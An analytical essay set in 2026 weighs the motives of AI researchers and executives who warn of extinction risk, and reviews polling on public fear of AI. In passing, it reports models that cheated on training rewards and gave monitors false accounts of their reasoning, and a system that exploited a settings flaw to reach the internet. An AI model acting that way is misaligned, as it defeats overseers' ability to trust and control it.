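Fame is a more plausible reward. The newsletter Big Technology points out that people who speak out against AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. It adds that this doesn't make their warnings wrong.

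Someone who mainly wanted fame could have waited two months and had the shares as well. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the shares were worth $500,000 and the fame $1 million. Leaving early would then be the better choice only if waiting cut the value of the fame by more than half. That might happen, because public interest fades and because giving up the shares itself drew coverage. But Sharma's resignation from the same company seven months earlier had reached about a hundredth as many people as Coxon's. Coxon therefore had little reason to expect a larger audience, and he told the Hindustan Times, in *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, that the response surprised him.

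A fame-seeker would also be tempted to claim more than he knew. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, although he expected the pressure to lead to that. He also rejected the label "whistleblower" because he had revealed no company secrets. But he gave many interviews, and his timetable became more urgent in them. He told one newspaper that things "could be out of control already" by the end of the following year. He said he had at first meant only to leave, then decided that the resignation could be useful. Someone sincerely trying to spread a warning would accept the same invitations as someone who enjoyed the attention, so his behaviour after the invitations stop will be better evidence of his motive.

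His earlier career counts against the idea that he was an activist waiting for a chance to act. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher", and a friend who thought pretraining was dangerous had once failed to persuade him to give it up. He moved to safety research only a week before he resigned. He began his post by describing his three years of doing the work he now condemned. That admission may soften charges of hypocrisy, since in Jillian Jordan's experiments people were much more forgiving of those who admitted doing what they condemned.

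Coxon was making two claims, that many people who build AI fear it could kill everyone, and that they are right to. He was well placed to know about the first, at least at the two companies where he had worked. Hubinger supported that claim in his reply, as did Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. The claim is less true of the whole field, where the typical researcher in Katja Grace's surveys put the risk at about 5%.

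Giving up shares adds almost no support to the second claim. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complains that commentators assumed the people making the technology must know best. A pretraining researcher should have a good idea of how quickly models are improving, but that doesn't make him an expert on whether a much more powerful model would escape human control or what it would then do.

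### Employees who stayed

Hubinger kept his salary and shares, so he gave up less than Coxon did by issuing his warning. He may have risked annoying his employer, but Anthropic has always presented itself as the company that takes these dangers seriously, and Amodei soon said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Hubinger also had something to gain, since a company that believes alignment is unsolved has a reason to give his team more money and people.

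The most informative part of Hubinger's reply was his admission that Anthropic had no plan. An employee trying to make the company look good would have said that it was closer to a solution than its rivals. Hubinger also said the company was trying its best, but a loyal employee would say that whether or not it was true. His admission deserves more weight because it went against his employer's interest.

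Hubinger could have a reason to stay in his job even if he believes the risk is above 10%. Stanciuc describes a trap in which everyone thinks the danger is real but nobody thinks they can stop it alone. Suppose Hubinger thought the chance of extinction was 10% with him in the job and 10.1% with someone less careful. By staying, he would save on average eight million of the eight billion people alive. A sincere person could find that convincing. But nobody can measure the 0.1-point difference, and the same calculation would let almost anyone justify a well-paid job at an AI company. Employees who rely on this argument could make it more credible by saying in advance what would persuade them to leave.

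Fewer current employees backed Coxon by name than some of the coverage suggested. Lichtenberg lists Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, and describes Benton as an Anthropic safety researcher. According to Hindustan Times, however, Benton had left Anthropic in late August to join METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Fortune (2026) counted two current Anthropic employees who had replied in agreement.

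Far more people had signed the July letter, but they risked little by signing. Amodei signed it, so Anthropic researchers who did the same were agreeing with their boss. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, signed too. OpenAI issued a supporting statement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and Altman told reporters that its researchers had helped to shape the letter (Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026)). The signatories were also asking for tools to slow down later, which would not affect anyone's work that year. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause, only the option of one. The letter is better evidence that concern had spread across rival companies than that any particular signatory was willing to make sacrifices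 for it.

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Axios's more than two dozen sources described models that cheated to earn rewards in training and gave false accounts of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them.

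These sources were anonymous, so they could not gain fame or a book deal by speaking out. Their fears also fit Coxon's claim that people in the industry say more in private than in public. Some employees accused executives of losing touch with how serious the risks were, and feared that they would put profit before safety. A company would not want those criticisms in the news, so it is less likely that one planted the story to make its product sound "too powerful to release". The report can't be used to estimate what share of the staff agree, because people who weren't worried had less reason to talk to a reporter.

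### Does fear sell AI?

People inside the AI industry, as well as outside it, have called warnings of doom a sales pitch. In spring 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model with dangerous cybersecurity skills, and Altman called this "fear-based marketing". The business magazine Fast Company pointed out that OpenAI released its own security tool not long afterwards and restricted access to it too. This suggests either that OpenAI had copied the marketing or that Altman had found good reasons for the restriction.

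Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, makes the fullest case in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. He argues that AI companies need enormous investment and must therefore seem to be selling the most powerful technology in history. He writes that if AI can destroy civilisation, it can surely deal with your emails. He accepts that the danger may be real and says the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not".

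That phrase turns his argument into one about effects. A sincere warning could attract investors by accident, as a doctor's honest warning about a strong drug might attract people who want something strong. Evidence that the companies *use* fear to sell would be warnings timed to product launches or fundraising and addressed to customers and investors. One would also expect the companies to stop issuing warnings when fear began to lose them business.

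There is some evidence of this kind. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it published a report describing both the model's new abilities and how people could misuse it. Quartz called an earlier essay by Amodei on the risks of AI partly a "positioning statement". Amodei used the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" 12 times, which describes a threat and a product equally well. Serazio notes that both companies were planning to sell shares to the public.

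But the warnings began before there were products to promote. Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. The September warnings don't suit an advertisement either. A company that wanted to impress customers might say that its model was dangerously powerful but safe in its hands, yet it would hardly want its head of alignment to say that the company had no plan.

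Fast Company argues that fear is bad for an AI company's brand. In an NBC poll in March 2026, 57% of respondents said the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, and the magazine asks readers to imagine Steve Jobs launching the iPhone with a talk on how it might undermine democracy. This evidence would be stronger if AI companies depended mainly on public approval. But much of their income comes from businesses, and a warning that frightens a voter may excite an investor. The best test would be to show business customers and investors descriptions of a model, some with a warning of extinction and some without, and see which made them more willing to buy or invest. Nobody in the dispute seems to have done this.

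Ball, unlike Serazio, argues that the industry spread the myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, and that the men now seem to believe it. If so, they are sincere, and Ball's complaint is that they have fooled themselves. Coxon's history fits this only partly. He took his fear of AI from *Superintelligence*, a book by Nick Bostrom, who had no AI product to sell. Coxon came across the book at school, years before he worked for an AI company.

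### Capture and collusion

Regulatory capture happens when companies get rules that serve them instead of the public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, applied the term to the law that Amodei outlined in November, Axios reported. Some supporters of faster AI development similarly see Coxon's resignation as part of a plot to bring in regulations that favour the biggest companies.

His publicity involved some coordination. Coxon told Hindustan Times that he decided alone, then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. Researchers at non-profits, some with funders linked to effective altruism, quickly spread his words. But none of this shows that he was helping big companies. Someone working for Anthropic's benefit would have praised it and asked for rules it could easily meet. Coxon said that neither company was acting responsibly and that a private firm should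 not be deciding whether to enter such a race.

The charge fits Amodei better. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A company near the front of the race would be glad to slow down on those terms. He also now says that slowing down in 2023, when Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, would have made little sense. He argues that models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful ones, whereas extra time would be useful now. That is reasonable, but both positions match what his company would have wanted at the time.

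In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, and limits on how far AI may speed up its own development. Testing and paperwork usually burden small companies more than large ones, which supports Sacks. Limits on self-improving AI would first affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, which does not support him. Anthropic's lobbying should eventually provide better evidence. A company seeking regulatory capture would fight any amendment that exempted smaller rivals or put most of the burden on the leaders, while a company mainly afraid of the most powerful systems could accept it.

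Frightening politicians to get favourable rules is also risky, because they may adopt unfavourable ones instead. After Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Amodei opposes a pause because he thinks it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

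Chatbot subscribers took the charge of collusion to court on 18 September, the Associated Press reported. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors.

Companies could want a joint slowdown even if AI were perfectly safe. Suppose two companies share a $30 billion market, and each can spend $10 billion racing to build a better model. If only one races, it takes $28 billion of the market and leaves the other with $2 billion. The table shows each company's profit.

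| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Company races | $5 billion | $18 billion |
| Company holds back | $2 billion | $15 billion |

Each company makes more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and make $5 billion each. If they had agreed to hold back, they would have made $15 billion each. Fear of extinction would give them another reason to want that agreement. A frightened executive and a greedy one would both call for everyone to slow down together, so we can learn little about an executive's motive from such a call.

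Their other conduct is somewhat more informative. Companies that fix prices or output usually try to hide it, whereas Amodei published his proposal and said that parts of it would need the government's permission. Inviting in outside evaluators is also unusual for a cartel, although its members do need some way to check that the others are keeping their word. The executives also did not clearly agree to produce less. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release what they developed.

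People who dismiss the warnings have interests too. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies and would lose business if AI development slowed. That interest doesn't prove Huang wrong, any more than Anthropic's share price proves Amodei wrong.

### What executives have risked

The newsletter Big Technology argues that the people giving the warnings are sincere, because the warnings could harm their own companies. Politicians might respond by halting data centre construction just when the companies need to grow quickly and are preparing to sell shares. The newsletter concludes that if the warnings are an attempt at marketing, they are "a massive failure".

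A warning can be meant as advertising even if it fails, so the executives' motives are better judged by how much harm they expected it to do. Altman said that, with so much happening on safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and ruled out a listing in 2026. He also said that OpenAI felt no pressure to list, which suggests that waiting was not much of a sacrifice (Zee News' *It can take over the internet*). Anthropic did sell its shares that autumn, while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown, and investors bought them even though the company talked about losing control of its product. The shares fell below their offer price for the first time on 24 November, the day the report on employees' fears appeared, according to International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, but one morning's trading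 can't show that the fears caused the fall.

Both companies have accepted some delays. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and Infobae reports that the company has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time. But the pause came after one of OpenAI's systems exploited a mistake in its settings to get limited access to the internet, so the company had an immediate problem to fix. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Neither company has said it will stop releasing new models.

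Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who wants much stronger action on AI risk, replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. At other times, he says, circumstances leave it no choice, and those decisions are no evidence of its motives.

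Altman said in September that it was "unacceptable" to take something like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade. His company has nevertheless continued to build more powerful systems. An executive who believed the figure might do that if he thought his rivals would carry on without him, but one who did not believe it could give the same reason.

A binding limit on all the leading companies, verified by outside inspectors, would take that reason away. Governments could offer one on terms that might let a competitor catch up. An executive who believes there is a 10% chance of everyone dying should accept it even if his company would lose its lead, while one who was selling fear or protecting a strong position would look for objections to the terms.

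## What the public says about extinction from AI

Voters will help decide whether governments act on the warnings of September 2026, and most have no way to check them. In 2022 hardly any Americans named AI when researchers asked what might wipe out humanity. Many more do now, and when pollsters raise the subject, a majority say they are worried. But most Americans distrust the heads of AI companies, and very few count AI among their most important issues.

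### Who mentions AI without prompting

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to make the public more aware of existential risks, asks Americans to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts people as aware of the danger from AI if their list includes AI, robots or computers. According to its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the summer of 2026.

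An open question avoids suggesting AI to respondents. But the sample was only 300 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and they probably hear more about AI than most Americans do. The survey's author says that some gave careless or contradictory answers, and doesn't think the 34% means much by itself. Respondents who named AI also may not think extinction is likely, since even those who expected humanity to survive the century had to list three events.

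The increase is more informative than the level. If each survey had about 300 respondents, the 10-point rise since December 2025 has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is probably real but could be as small as 3 points. The Observatory also suggests, more cautiously, that awareness is growing faster than before. But awareness had grown by 9 points in the 20 months before December 2025, and a 3-point rise in eight months would be no faster. The latest survey came out before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so his warning can't explain the increase. The Observatory attributes it to rapid progress in AI and the summer's news about AI systems that escaped control.

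### The same question since 2023

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table gives the share who said they were very or somewhat concerned.

| Date | Concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
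| March–April 2026 | 45% |

The first figure comes from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), which had 20,810 respondents. YouGov asked 1,989 people the question that November. Later samples were mostly about 1,100, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, YouGov (2025) and YouGov's *AI* (2026). Chance could easily explain a change of two or three points between samples of that size, but not the fall to 36% or the recovery.

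By this measure, Americans were no more worried in the spring of 2026 than three years earlier, despite the 2023 statement on extinction and the warnings that followed. The Observatory's figures are consistent with this, because someone who told YouGov in 2023 that they were somewhat concerned may never have thought about the subject until the pollster mentioned it, and may now think of it unprompted.

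Some people also express concern about almost any disaster on a pollster's list. In an earlier YouGov poll on nine possible causes of human extinction, one American in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine. In the same poll, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons and 25% for an alien invasion. The figure for aliens suggests that an answer of "somewhat likely" may mean little.

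### Why the headline figures differ

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that few surveys have repeated the same question about AI for long enough to show a trend. Journalists therefore tend to compare polls that used different questions.

In one of these polls, 27% of 3,008 registered voters said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The research firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, within a week of Coxon's post. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Two weeks later, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported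 that 38% were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

| Poll, 2026 | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March–April | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| Jain, May–June | Extinction from AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
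| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Differences in wording explain much of why the figures in this table fall by 18 points in two months and then almost triple by the autumn, so the table is poor evidence of a trend in fear of extinction. People can be concerned about something they think unlikely, as many airline passengers are about a crash, so questions about concern get higher figures than questions about likelihood. Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten" is also easier to agree with than "will cause the end".

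Politico's respondents had to decide for themselves what counts as a moderate risk. The typical AI researcher in Katja Grace's surveys gives a 5% chance of extinction or something similar, and could reasonably call that very small or, given the stakes, moderate. Unclear wording is a less likely explanation for the 17% who chose "almost certain", because they were far more pessimistic than most experts. Another 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none, according to 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, a Russian report of the poll.

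In Britain, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) used yet another wording. On 10 September it asked whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". Someone who put the chance at 2% might give either answer.

### Did September's warnings change minds?

Pollsters can best judge the effect of the warnings by repeating a question they had asked before. Quinnipiac repeated one about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% expected more harm, up 11 points from a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). At the end of September, after the warnings had dominated the news for three weeks, the figure was 53%, so Americans had not become more pessimistic about AI in their own lives.

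General pessimism about AI seems to have levelled off before September. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two surveys, from February–March and June–July, and 1,241 people took part in both. The share of them who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, which is within the margin of error. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, so the same people did change their minds about other things. Annenberg did not ask about extinction, and both surveys came before the September warnings, so they are useful mainly as a baseline.

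A person could become much more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to make daily life worse. Some evidence suggests that the events of September did increase worry. YouGov published its 18–21 September poll under the title *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). After the week of the warnings, it also published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

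In another British poll, by Opinium, almost one person in four said they had cut down on AI or stopped using it because of the warnings, and most of these had only cut down (LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*). About a third of people aged 18 to 34 said the same. But people often misremember how much they use something and why they cut down, and some may have answered this way to show disapproval of AI. The companies' records of British users would be a better test.

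So the warnings probably alarmed some people, but nobody has yet shown how many. The clearest test would be to repeat YouGov's question about the end of the human race and the Observatory's open question, and compare the answers with those from before September.

### Believing people one does not trust

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. Yet 73% shared the concern about human survival that several of these leaders had just expressed. Since 74% and 73% add up to 147%, at least 47% of Americans were both worried and distrustful.

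One explanation is that the executives were speaking against their own interests, which gives a claim more weight in Young and de-Wit's model. About half of respondents to the Politico poll thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26% called the warnings marketing. Many people apparently think the executives are sincere in these warnings but don't trust them in general.

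But this can't be the whole explanation. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk and only about half thought the leaders sincere, more than a tenth of Americans saw the risk without being convinced that the leaders meant what they said. If people believe in the danger because of the leaders' candour, those who call the warnings marketing should be much less afraid than those who think the leaders sincere. Public First could test this by comparing how worried the two groups are.

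Distrust may also be a reason for fear, since anyone who thinks reckless people run AI companies has more cause to worry about what those companies are building. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. The public may therefore have accepted a different message from the one intended by Coxon and Amodei, who were mainly worried about losing control of the machines.

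Another possibility is that people who dislike AI will agree with almost any negative statement about it. Dislike of AI is common. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* describes a King's College London survey in which 48% of the public would rather avoid AI and only 24% thought it positive for humanity. In the United States, Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half or more of every age group were more concerned than excited about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll with YouGov in which Americans who expect AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats the Politico result mainly as a sign of how strong this hostility is.

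Dislike of AI and fear of extinction from it don't seem to be the same thing. In Annenberg's summer survey, non-users were more likely than heavy users to expect AI to be bad for the country, by 54% to 29%. But in YouGov's earlier poll on causes of extinction, frequent users were more likely than non-users to be concerned about AI ending humanity, by 63% to 37%. The surveys are from different years, however, and the first enthusiasts for AI tools may have been unusual people.

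Films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* showed people what an AI takeover might look like long before any company warned of one. This could explain why YouGov found nearly half of Americans concerned as early as April 2023, a month before the heads of the leading companies signed the statement on extinction. It doesn't explain why only 7% of the Observatory's sample had thought of AI in December 2022, almost four decades after the first *Terminator* film. Films may have made people more willing to accept the idea when a pollster raises it, without making them think of it as a real danger. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that films can even do harm, by leaving audiences with the impression that AI takeover is as fictional as superhero villains.

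These explanations can all be partly true. An experiment could test the first against the others by attributing the same warning to an AI executive, a university scientist or no one in particular. If the public listens because executives are speaking against their interests, the executive should be the most persuasive when readers know how the warning could hurt the company.

### Parties and countries

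Fear of extinction from AI used to be about equally common among American liberals and conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026 the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. Liberals could have become more worried at any time in those three years, so the change is poor evidence about the effect of September's warnings.

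Other polls show partisan gaps of very different sizes. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and 17% of each group thought it almost certain (The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026)). A few days later, YouGov found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. CBS News, polling in the same week, reported that views did not closely follow party.

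There has been less disagreement about everyday worries. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats are more concerned than excited. A study by Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, and that demographics explained only 8% of its variation. The parties differ more about what to do. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 58% of Republicans.

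American opinion on climate change also began with a small gap between the parties, which widened as politicians took sides. Voters now have similar cues from politicians on AI, since Trump has dismissed the warnings and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. But unlike Republicans' worry about warming, conservatives' worry about extinction from AI has not declined. Among Trump voters in the Politico poll, slightly more favoured a pause in AI development (44%) than wanted it to continue (40%), so many of them evidently don't take their view of AI from the president.

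Politico's pollsters questioned 12,407 people in six countries. The Russian report gives the share of people who see a risk in uncontrolled AI as 50.8% in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France, 47.7% in the United States and 45.1% in Germany. But the American figure matches the 48% who wanted a pause, not the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk, so the other figures probably also measure support for a pause. In Spain, 39.8% wanted development to continue. All six countries are in Europe or North America, so the poll does not measure opinion in China or India.

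### How much the danger matters to people

Many people who say that AI could end humanity don't treat it as a priority. In the poll Jain describes, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which leaves about 2% who both expected extinction and made AI a priority. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else. Voters who expected extinction were therefore only slightly more likely than others to make AI a priority.

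One possible reason is that the question set no date, so some people may have been thinking of the distant future. Others may doubt that a politician could do anything about the danger. Jain argues that the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. One of Jain's colleagues feared that opinion would not change without a crisis.

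In YouGov's spring survey, only 18% of respondents were very concerned about AI ending the human race, while 63% were very concerned about fake video and audio and 45% about AI replacing human jobs.

Support for slowing AI depends a good deal on the answers a poll offers. The 48% who favoured a pause in the Politico poll chose an answer that described AI as already "good enough". Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted American companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. In the CBS News poll, very few wanted to stop AI altogether. Most respondents wanted slower development but also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both goals can be met only if China moves more slowly still, and the poll didn't ask which one people would give up if China didn't.

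People agree more about safety rules than about the risk of extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. A politician who wanted such rules would have public support whether or not voters expected extinction.

### Which warnings make people act

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 people each answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

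Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most groups, though fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast things can grow, and find it hard to care about dangers they can't connect with their own lives.

This method makes people choose between messages, so they can't rate every one highly. It shows which messages people prefer, but not how many would act on any of them. A message could come last and still persuade thousands of people to write to Congress, or come first and persuade hardly anyone. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction. One badly written message about a chatbot therapist pulled down the average for mental health, which the paper still recommends as a campaign subject.

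The researchers work for organisations that want the public to demand tougher AI policy, so they had a reason to find out what works. But they didn't observe anyone signing a petition. The average also doesn't show whether a message wins over a few people who then do a great deal, which was Yudkowsky's aim in 2010. The test took place before the accidents and resignations of 2026 made the danger seem less remote. Climate researchers have found a similar gap between attention and action. The gloomiest message they tested made people share more posts but do less work to plant trees.

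### Do warnings of extinction distract people from present harms?

In Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's experiments, reading about catastrophic risks did not make people less worried about the harms AI is already causing. Participants remained much more concerned about those harms than about extinction, whatever headlines they had read. YouGov's figures for fake videos and lost jobs suggest the same ranking. If warnings of extinction were crowding out other worries, one would expect to see a larger effect after three years of publicity.

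The experiments measured worry, which people don't have to ration as they do money and time. A stricter test for distraction would ask people to read headlines about either present harms or extinction, then divide a fixed sum between charities that work on each.

### An audience at Harvard

A longer and more personal appeal may work better than a headline. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke to about 180 people at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 attendees who completed the same survey before and after the event.

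Among the 89 people, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, so it could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The average rose by just 6 points, from about 51% to 57%. While 29 people raised their estimates and 6 lowered them, 54 did not change them.

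The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most, with nine raising them and nobody lowering them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Before the event, people gave much the same estimates however well they knew the arguments, but afterwards the better-informed were less worried on average. Soares's case may work best on people who haven't heard the replies, or the experts may have already taken his arguments into account.

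The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Of the 129 people who answered the first survey, 40 had no matching answers from the second, and unconvinced people may have been more likely to leave early. Some who stayed may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, although the survey was anonymous.

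Soares and Kestin, who were on stage that evening, wrote the paper themselves. They report these weaknesses openly, but a study of a talk's persuasiveness would be more convincing from someone who hadn't given it. The study also had no comparison group, such as people who heard a sceptic speak for the same length of time. The second survey took place the same evening, but in Hovland and Weiss's experiment the advantage of a trusted source had disappeared after four weeks. A survey of the same audience in April would therefore have been more useful than another question that night.
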